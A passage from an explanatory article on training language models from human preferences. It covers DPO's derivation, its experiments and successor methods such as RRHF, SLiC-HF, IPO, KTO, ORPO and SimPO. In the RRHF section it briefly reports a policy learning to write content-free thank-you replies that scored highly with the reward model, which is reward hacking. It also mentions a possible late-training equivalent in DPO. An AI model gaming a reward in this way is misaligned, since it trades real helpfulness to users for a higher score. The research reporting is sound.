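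| SFT only | Not at all | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tunes on the chosen answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | Fine-tunes repeatedly on its own highest-reward samples | 35.6 | not run |
| Binary reward conditioning | Fine-tunes on both answers, each tagged good or bad, then requests good ones | 32.4 | not run |

PPO ranked first with both kinds of judge. Its result with human judges was slightly above ChatGPT's 52.9%, but the team treated this with caution because they did not expect a 7-billion-parameter model to be substantially better than ChatGPT. Some of PPO's gain may come from longer answers. The human judges preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and PPO's answers averaged 637 characters, compared with 278 for the SFT model. The paper gives the 637 figure in tokens, but this is evidently a slip, since the models could write at most 300 tokens.

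The simulated and human rankings of systems had a correlation of 0.98, but they included GPT-4 at one end and the untuned LLaMA 7B at the other, which any competent judge would place correctly. Still, the trained methods came in the same order in both rankings, except that the human judges preferred the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to Alpaca, which was fine-tuned on 52,000, and the simulated judges did not.

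Binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning train on the preference pairs without a reward model, and both did worse than SFT alone. Dubois and colleagues concluded that a reward model "may be an important ingredient" in learning from preferences. DPO is a counterexample, since it trains no separate reward model and tied with PPO in the simulator when a later revision of the paper added it, though the team did not test it with human judges. The two failed methods were much cruder than DPO. FeedME discards the rejected answer, and reward conditioning trains the model to write the rejected answer too, under a different tag, so neither makes a rejected answer less likely relative to the chosen one.

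They also reported how much computing the work took, and the figures suggest that PPO was not entirely out of reach. Their best PPO models needed 40 to 80 steps, which took under two hours on one machine with eight A100s. SFT took under an hour. A laboratory with one such machine and the necessary expertise could train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO in an afternoon. It also had to know when to stop, because the later steps of the full 390-step run made the model worse.

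A group could not carry its settings over between simulated and human labels, because the best weight for the KL penalty was 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones. Training on the noisy simulator also did not produce a good model. Human judges preferred the result to text-davinci-003 43% of the time, no better than SFT alone. When the team trained on labels from the consistent GPT-4 annotator instead, the figure was 50%, about half of the gain from human labels. The GPT-4 annotator was therefore more useful for making a usable model, though worse for research, and later datasets such as UltraFeedback relied on GPT-4 in much this way.

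### What the DPO experiments used

Rafailov and colleagues ran three experiments and assembled almost all the ingredients from what others had published.

| Experiment | Starting model | Source of preference pairs | PPO for comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | OpenAI's GPT-2-large | A public sentiment classifier | Open library code | The same classifier |
| Summarisation | CarperAI's fine-tuned GPT-J | OpenAI's Reddit comparisons | trlX | GPT-4, checked against volunteers |
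| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues | A public checkpoint | GPT-4 |

For its sentiment experiment, "Direct Preference Optimization" sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 opening phrases from film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and paired them in all six ways, which gave 150,000 pairs without human labelling. The main text credits the PPO code to trlX, but an appendix describes a run with the default settings of "the TRL library", so it is unclear which library supplied the sentiment baseline.

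The Stanford team trained DPO without anyone labelling new preference pairs by hand. It collected human judgments from volunteers only to check GPT-4's evaluations of summaries. But the data and models it relied on were only partly open. Two companies had paid for the human preference data, and GPT-4 was a commercial model whose weights OpenAI did not publish.

Rafailov and colleagues do not list Alpaca or OpenAssistant among their datasets. Alpaca was unsuitable because it has only one answer to each prompt and DPO needs two. OpenAssistant's rankings would have yielded pairs, but they had been public for only about a month. Both datasets contributed more to research on comparing methods. Alpaca supplied the instructions for AlpacaFarm's training data, and Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaFarm's evaluation set against 200 real user requests from Alpaca's public demo. The demo's terms of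 use did not let them publish those requests, so they assembled the evaluation set from five existing sources. OpenAssistant provided 188 of its 805 prompts, and Anthropic's helpfulness data provided 129.

Limited access to models affected how Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO. In principle, they write, one samples answers from the reference model and has people compare them, but in practice one would like to reuse public preference data. If the SFT model that wrote the answers is available, they start training from it. If it is not, as with the Anthropic dialogues, they first fine-tune a base model on the preferred answers alone and use the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the answers in the dataset. This step makes up for Anthropic not having released the model that wrote the answers. It leaves DPO's loss function unchanged, so it does not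 by itself show that limited access affected how they derived the method.

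## How DPO works and how it was tested

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises in the third stage of RLHF, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. PPO does this by sampling answers and adjusting the policy in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues instead derived a formula for the optimal policy and used it to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The loss that normally trains a reward model can then train the policy.

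### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x and suppose that every possible answer y has a known reward r(x, y). The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so both parts of the objective fit into one sum over answers:

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

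This resembles a KL divergence between the policy and the product in square brackets, which is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The products do not add up to 1, however, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), fixes that:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective now equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The policy that maximizes the objective is therefore π*.

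Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With β at 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which add up to Z = 3.78. Dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, 36%, 59% and 5%. With β at 0.5 the rewards count for more, and the probabilities become 18%, 81% and 1%.

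Rafailov and colleagues credit this closed form to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. By itself, it is little help in training a language model because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 answers of 50 tokens. PPO's value network has to approximate a term that contains the same sum.

The Stanford team used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

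r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β at 1, the second answer's probability rose from 30% to 59%. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.67, and adding log Z, which is 1.33, gives the original reward of 2. For the first answer, which fell from 50% to 36%, the sum is −0.33 + 1.33, or 1.

The formula still contains Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels:

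P(answer 1 preferred) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

In the example, 0.67 − (−0.33) is 1, which is also the difference between the rewards of 2 and 1. A language model can compute every remaining quantity, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The optimal policy π* is unknown, so the last step puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the parameters that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

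DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) )

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with the reward replaced by β log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Their subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, that people often think DPO only trains a policy, when it also learns a reward model.

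Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can express any preferences that a reward function can, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences, and exactly one in each such group has the implicit form. The paper derives a version of DPO for rankings of more than two answers, in which Z(x) also cancels, though Lambert notes that people use it far less.

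### One pair and one update

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that direction is

β · w · (∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)), where w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

The two gradients raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The weight w is the probability of preferring the rejected answer under the policy's current implicit rewards.

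Consider one pair, with β at 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −36 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 |
| Implicit reward (difference × 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.1), or 0.525. The loss is −log 0.525, or 0.644, and the weight is 0.475. These values are still close to those at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model and every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

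To predict an 82% preference, the policy needs a gap of 1.5 between the implicit rewards. With β at 0.1, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers must be 15 larger than under the reference model. So far it is only 1 larger. With β at 0.5, an increase of 3 would be enough. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF. But the DPO code never computes a KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

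The policy in this example is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, but the reference model is about 400 times as likely, and the DPO loss is lower because of this improvement. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define a measure of accuracy that matches what the loss trains. It counts how often the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. They caution that a high score does not establish that the model writes better answers, since both probabilities can fall while their ratio improves.

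Rafailov and colleagues tested training without the weight, using an "unlikelihood" baseline that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with no reference model. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this objective always rewards making the rejected answer less likely, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. In DPO, w shrinks towards zero as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and the pair contributes less to the update. The reference model is frozen, so it affects each update only through w.

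The DPO paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but the appendix that derives it swaps the chosen and rejected answers inside the weight. That error would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

### What DPO removes from training

DPO needs preference pairs, a policy and the reference model's probabilities, but no separate reward model, value network or sampling during training. The table below shows the memory for models with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number. The last column adds a gradient and one running average for each trained parameter, but leaves out activations. RMSprop, the optimiser in the DPO experiments, keeps this running average.

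| Method | Networks in memory | Parameters only | With gradients and running averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 56 GB | 112 GB |
| DPO | 2 | 28 GB | 56 GB |
| DPO, cached reference | 1 | 14 GB | 42 GB |
| SFT | 1 | 14 GB | 42 GB |

Caching is possible because neither the reference model nor the dataset changes. A group can run the reference model over all the pairs once, store two log-probabilities for each pair, and then remove the model from memory. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by 50%. That is right for the memory that holds the parameters, but when all of them are being trained, the saving in the table is 14 GB out of 56, or a quarter. The saving is closer to half with LoRA, where gradients and running averages take up little memory.

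With caching, DPO needs the same memory as SFT except for activations, which are larger because each prompt comes with two answers. The computation is also similar to SFT's. The policy processes both answers in parallel, followed by one backward pass and one update. DPO avoids PPO's repeated passes over a batch and its token-by-token sampling.

The loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, subtracts them and applies the sigmoid and the logarithm. A group with working SFT code could add it in a few lines. Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and raised the learning rate gradually from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps. They set β to 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries, and report almost no tuning.

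DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, while PPO can also use prompts that nobody has labelled, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. DPO also cannot correct a fault that appears only in the policy's new answers, because it generates no answers during training.

### The sentiment experiment

In most RLHF experiments nobody knows the true reward, so a bad result could come from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their sentiment test, where the classifier that labelled the preference pairs also served as the true reward. The policy received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to write a positive continuation.

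The researchers compared DPO with PPO, a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's, unlikelihood training, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers only. A method can always get more reward by drifting further from the reference model, so they ran the methods at several settings, for 22 runs in all. They gave DPO four values of β from 0.05 to 5 and PPO four targets for the KL divergence from 3 to 12. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the divergence from the reference model.

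DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It outperformed even PPO trained with the true rewards, so PPO's disadvantage did not come from its reward model. But PPO and DPO have the same optimum, and a perfect optimiser with access to the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO. The result is therefore evidence that this PPO, which the team had already improved over the library version, was far from its best performance. DPO found a better solution with less effort, but a well-tuned PPO might match it.

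The pairs also departed from the Bradley-Terry model, because the more positive continuation always won. Under that model, the less positive one would sometimes have won, especially when the two scores were close. DPO still did well, so in this task it could tolerate some mismatch between the preference model and the data.

### Summaries and news articles

In the summarisation experiment, DPO, PPO and fine-tuning on the chosen summaries all started from CarperAI's fine-tuned GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones at a range of sampling temperatures.

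GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. PPO's best result, also at temperature 0, was 57%. DPO also had a higher best result than best-of-n sampling. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries hardly improved on the starting model. PPO was more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high settings it could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J.

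A four-point lead is small, and it depends on GPT-4's judgments. To check those judgments, the team recruited 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, and had each compare 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it chose the summary that better covered the important points, and with the concise prompt, it also considered whether the summary left out unimportant details. The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured each method over PPO at temperature 0.

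| Method compared with PPO | Human judgments | People | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58 | 54 | 47 |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43 | 32 | 27 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17 | 12 | 13 |

People preferred DPO's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. The margin of error would be about six points either way if the 272 judgments were independent, but it is somewhat wider because two people judged each DPO summary and their answers are related. DPO's advantage over this PPO model is therefore probably real but not firmly established.

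GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries more often with the simple prompt and DPO's more often with the concise one. The researchers found that with the simple prompt it chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. On individual DPO comparisons, GPT-4 with that prompt agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as another volunteer, but not reliable enough to judge a difference of a few points.

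Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the models could summarise text other than Reddit posts. They gave the same DPO and PPO models news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of the comparisons and PPO 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models did much worse than on Reddit posts, where they had beaten the human summaries, but DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. The team calls this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, though they tested only one pair of models on one new kind of text.

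### Dialogue

The dialogue experiment is the closest to how people use chatbots, but it is the weakest comparison with PPO. The team tested its DPO-trained Pythia-2.8B on conversations with one question and one reply, and asked GPT-4 whether the model's reply was more helpful than the one people had preferred in Anthropic's dataset.

DPO was the only method that improved on the dataset's preferred replies without needing heavy computation when generating replies. It matched or beat best-of-128 sampling, which stood in for PPO because the public PPO checkpoint had failed. This substitute is reasonable, since both methods use a learned reward and the gains from sampling more replies levelled off between 64 and 128. But the comparison does not show how a well-trained PPO model would have done on this data.

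GPT-4 also made mistakes in this test. When one user asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model answered nine, then described an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had made up. GPT-4 chose the dataset's reply, 11, as the accurate one. The DPO model's performance dipped slightly late in training, and the researchers wondered whether this was the direct-method equivalent of exploiting a reward model's errors.

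No experiment used a model with more than 6 billion parameters, and the team listed scaling to much larger models as future work. The PPO baselines were also weaker than later ones. The Hugging Face team's PPO model later scored nearly 80% against human summaries, compared with 57% for PPO and 61% for DPO in the DPO paper. The results aren't directly comparable because the judge and base model were different, but they suggest that PPO could do much better than 57%.

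### When DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. The algebra is exact for the optimal policy π*, but in practice training relies on a limited number of preference pairs, a network that cannot represent every distribution, and human choices that may not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

The derivation allows the policy to assign any probabilities to the answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO goes wrong with a more limited policy, even with unlimited data that follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely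 and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

If almost all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers, the policy can reflect people's preference for the first only by raising θ. With β at 2, DPO settles at a θ of about 0.5, which makes the best answer less likely and lowers the average reward to about 1.88. A reward model with a separate value for each answer would learn all three rewards from the same data, because a few comparisons involve the second answer. Reinforcement learning would then lower θ and increase the average reward. A language model has far more parameters than this policy but also far more possible answers, so the example shows that the failure can happen without showing how often it does.

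The limitation can also favour DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked through the combinations, assuming unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

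Small reward models are fairly common. For example, OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Information that a small reward model loses cannot reach the policy.

When data is limited, DPO can do worse than methods that train a reward model. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model trained to use few features needs roughly k log d samples, up to a constant factor, while the number DPO needs grows with d because its training mixes the features together. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 70. Because these figures leave out constants and the task is artificial, they are a poor guide to the size of the difference in a real model.

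Limited data also causes a problem when each pair has only one label. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the best fit is a reward gap of 0.85, and with β at 0.1 the policy should shift its log-probabilities by 8.5 and stop. But with a single label the preference looks unanimous, and a sufficiently flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap indefinitely. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted in this way. A separate reward model can overfit in the same way, since it trains on the same loss, but PPO then measures how far the policy has moved and penalises it, which DPO does not do.

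DPO and the reward model in the usual form of RLHF both make the Bradley-Terry assumption, which requires the log-odds of preferences to add up across any three answers. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 1 in each case, so the log-odds of A over C must be about 2, which means that about 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 73%, no set of scores fits all three preferences, even though the majority preferences still give a consistent order. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this error.

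Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods share an objective only if the reference model is good enough for the RLHF optimum to give every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, they say, DPO can lower its loss while the policy continues to favour rejected answers. In the pair worked through above, for example, the policy has improved on the reference model but still favours the rejected answer.

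Yang and colleagues' warning about the reference model is sound, but their claim about different objectives is harder to accept. Substituting π* into the Bradley-Terry model is valid whichever answer π* favours, and with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a flexible policy, π* minimises the DPO loss. They acknowledge that RLHF also favours the rejected answer in these cases, as the best compromise between the reward and the KL penalty. In the worked pair, the reference model's log-probability is 6 higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one. With β at 0.1, the RLHF optimum favours the chosen answer only if its reward is more than 0.6 higher, which corresponds to more than about 65% of people preferring it.

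## Other direct methods and the requirement each one removes

DPO still required a reference model, pairs of answers with a clear winner and, in most cases, a round of SFT beforehand. Other researchers were removing parts of RLHF at about the same time, some of them before DPO appeared. Over the following year, several groups worked on removing the requirements that DPO had kept.

### Sampling inside the training loop

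In April 2023, two papers separated the slow step of generating new answers from the training updates, but both methods still relied on a reward model to score the answers.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, gathered several answers to each prompt before training began. The answers could come from the model itself, from ChatGPT or from people, and a reward model put them in order. The policy has its own score for an answer, p, which is the answer's average log-probability per token. The loss is

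RRHF loss = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log π(best|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers to the prompt. If the worse of two answers averages −1.0 per token and the better one −1.4, the pair adds 0.4 to the loss. It adds nothing once the better answer has the higher average. The last term is ordinary SFT on the top-ranked answer. All this took 30 more lines of Python than SFT, and the team worked from Alpaca's training script. On eight A100s, sampling took four to six hours and training took about as long again.

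On Anthropic's dialogues, annotators preferred RRHF's replies 27% of the time and PPO's 25%, and rated the rest as ties. The PPO run used trlX's settings, and a better-tuned one might have won. Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling from the policy as it trained. The average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the model had learned to write friendly replies with no content, thanking the user and offering more help. Adding a KL penalty fixed this and gave a better score than PPO, but it again required a reference model and a coefficient to tune. RRHF can normally do without the penalty because its answers are fixed in advance, so the policy cannot shift toward new text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

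*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler loop. The model generates 8 to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each, and the model is fine-tuned on those answers with the SFT loss. The cycle repeats until the reward stops rising, which took 10 to 18 rounds. RAFT still samples answers, but in a separate stage, so the GPUs hold only one model at a time. One round is much the same as expert iteration in AlpacaFarm.

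The RAFT team had eight GPUs with 48 GB each. PPO ran out of memory with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the team used a 3-billion-parameter one and ran PPO with LoRA, while RAFT trained every parameter of LLaMA 7B. RAFT reached a mean reward of 2.29 in five to seven hours, compared with 2.08 in 8.7 hours for PPO. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT to PPO by 66 to 14 when PPO's KL weight was 0.1 but only by 44 to 32 when it was 0.05, so part of RAFT's lead came from the choice of PPO setting.

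### The reward model

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, February 2023) introduced the oldest of these methods. It turns each preference pair into a single text made up of the prompt, the word "Bad", the rejected answer, the word "Good" and the chosen answer. A pretrained model trains on this text with the usual next-token loss, which is not computed on the feedback words. Users then end their prompts with "Good" to get good answers. The method needs no reward model, reference model or separate SFT stage.

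The two answers in a pair are often alike, so the model could lower its loss by copying the first one. To discourage this, the Berkeley researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. They hired 75 labelers, who preferred the method's summaries 45% of the time and a PPO model's 31% of the time; the rest were ties. For dialogue, the figures were 37% and 23%. The method did slightly worse than SFT at small model sizes, and its long training texts take more compute to process.

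AlpacaFarm's binary reward conditioning, a closely related method, trains the model on one tagged answer at a time. It did worse than SFT in AlpacaFarm's tests, but the Berkeley group found that a similar baseline beat SFT. The two groups used different models and data, and neither result shows how well tagging works in general.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came from Google in May 2023. Their loss for a preference pair is

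SLiC-HF loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x)) − λ log π(target|x)

The first term is a hinge loss that, with δ at 1, falls to zero once the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. In the pair worked through for DPO, the log-probabilities were −40 for the chosen answer and −35 for the rejected one, so the term is 6. The second term is the SFT loss on a target answer, weighted by λ, and it keeps the policy near the SFT model without a copy of that model in memory. Since none of PPO's three other networks is in memory, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the method needs a quarter of PPO's parameter memory.

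SLiC-HF has two versions. In one, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each Reddit post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament to produce pairs. In the other, the policy trains directly on OpenAI's human comparisons, with no ranking model and no sampling. As a baseline, the team used the summaries OpenAI had published from its 6-billion-parameter PPO model, because they considered implementing and tuning PPO correctly "non-trivial". People preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to the PPO summaries 66% of the time. With a reward model in place of the ranking model, the figure was 56%, which is within the margin of error. The SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two systems did about equally well.

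Human raters evaluated only the tournament version. The ranking model scored the direct version's summaries higher than human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 45% for the SFT model and 86% for the best tournament version. But the direct version's summaries kept getting longer throughout training, so the team used the ranking model to choose the best checkpoint. A group without a ranking model would have needed another way to decide when to stop training.

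Lambert calls SLiC-HF technically the first modern direct method, though Chain of Hindsight, which is three months older, would come first if methods that train on tagged answers count. He writes that SLiC-HF did not catch on "due to a combination of factors" but names none of them, and adds that it is hard to reconstruct why a method spreads. Any explanation is conjecture, since nobody has tested why groups chose DPO over SLiC-HF, but the SLiC-HF paper contains some possible reasons. The version that people rated still needed a large ranking model, and the direct version was unstable. The team tested only T5, an older Google model, and only on Reddit summaries, while many open groups were building chat assistants on LLaMA. DPO came out in the same month with a derivation from the RLHF objective, a dialogue experiment and stable training from pairs alone.

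### The Bradley-Terry model and clear winners

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped this assumption in October 2023 with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they objected that maximising Bradley-Terry rewards does not always produce an intuitively good policy for people's actual preferences. They also argued that a learned reward model limits overfitting, and that DPO, which has no such model, may end up always giving the same answer.

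IPO instead maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Algebra similar to DPO's leads to

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x))

Here h measures how far the policy has widened the gap between the two answers since training began. With τ at 0.1, the target for h is 5, and the loss rises if h goes past it. A single label per pair therefore no longer pushes the gap towards infinity, as it can in DPO. If many people vote on a pair and 70% favour one answer, the loss is lowest when h is 2, because the 30% who disagree reduce the best value from 5.

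According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the case for IPO is that DPO overfits and neglects the KL penalty when preferences are certain or nearly so, whereas IPO always pulls the policy towards the reference model. But the paper adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from the reference model's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can also reach IPO's fixed target and still favour the rejected answer. In the worked DPO pair, the reference model's log-probability was 6 higher for the rejected answer, so a policy that reaches IPO's target of 5 has zero loss on that pair but still favours the rejected answer by 1.

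Pairs without a clear winner are another problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties no probability. Developers commonly discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added near-ties to DPO's data for translation and summarisation, and the models got worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. They then tried two older models that allow ties in place of Bradley-Terry. In one, from 1967, the first answer wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is the difference in rewards, and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after both answers' chances of winning. With α at log 3, two equally good answers each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. Training on a tied pair now pushes d towards zero. With these losses, adding ties did no harm, but the main gain was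 that the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

### Paired answers

Many products collect only single judgments, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, and DPO cannot use these as they are. In February 2024, researchers at Stanford and the company Contextual AI removed the requirement for paired comparisons with *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

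In KTO, r is the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and the reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. The loss for one answer is

- marked good: λ · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
- marked bad: λ · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

The weight λ can differ between good and bad answers, which helps when a dataset has many more of one than the other. With r = 2, z = 1, and β = λ = 1, an answer marked good has a loss of 0.27, and the policy is already doing fairly well. If the same answer is marked bad, the loss is 0.73, and the update makes the answer less likely.

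The KTO team reports that KTO matches or outperforms methods trained on pairs, although its training labels show only whether each answer was desirable. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the idea to image generators, also describes KTO as robust to noisy labels. KTO still needs the reference model to compute both r and z.

### The reference model and the SFT stage

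*ORPO* (2024), from the Korean institute KAIST, folds SFT and preference training into one stage that starts from a pretrained model. Its loss adds a comparison to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

ORPO loss = −log π(chosen|x) − λ log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) ), where odds = P / (1 − P)

In practice, P is an average probability per token. If it is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, the ratio is 4, and the comparison term is 0.22λ. The calculation does not use a reference model.

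Two ORPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 11.3% and 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a stronger reference system. They averaged 7.2 and 7.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 also grades. The ORPO team says these AlpacaEval scores are higher than those of larger instruction-tuned models. A reward model also preferred ORPO's answers to those of SFT and RLHF at every model size, and its preference for ORPO over DPO grew with size. This is weak evidence, because the reward model may share the biases of the preference data. The team acknowledges that it compared ORPO with only a few other methods.

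*SimPO* (2024), by researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton, keeps the SFT stage and drops only the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, as RRHF does for its scores. *MDPO* (2025) gives the loss as

SimPO loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ ), where r(y) = β log π(y|x) / length of y

The margin γ sets how far ahead the chosen answer has to be. If the chosen answer from the worked pair has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 35, their average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 and −1.0. SimPO therefore ranks the chosen answer higher, even though its total log-probability is lower. With β at 10 and γ at 1, the loss is 0.31. Dividing by length avoids pushing the policy towards longer answers merely because of their totals, and the SimPO team says its gains do not come from length.

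The SimPO paper's main claim is that SimPO consistently outperforms existing methods across training setups, and the MDPO researchers repeat it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says SimPO saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the SimPO paper notes in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory if its code ran the reference model separately, though this was not standard practice. A group that caches the reference model's log-probabilities therefore saves little memory by using SimPO.

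Training with no reference model risks the collapse that Rafailov and colleagues saw in their unlikelihood baseline, which repeated one word over and over. ORPO and SimPO are partly protected because the sigmoid shrinks the update on a pair once the gap between the two responses' scores is wide enough. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that SimPO can still drift or become unstable under aggressive training, but it doesn't test this.

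The table sets these methods beside PPO and DPO. "Before" means that sampling happens once, ahead of training.

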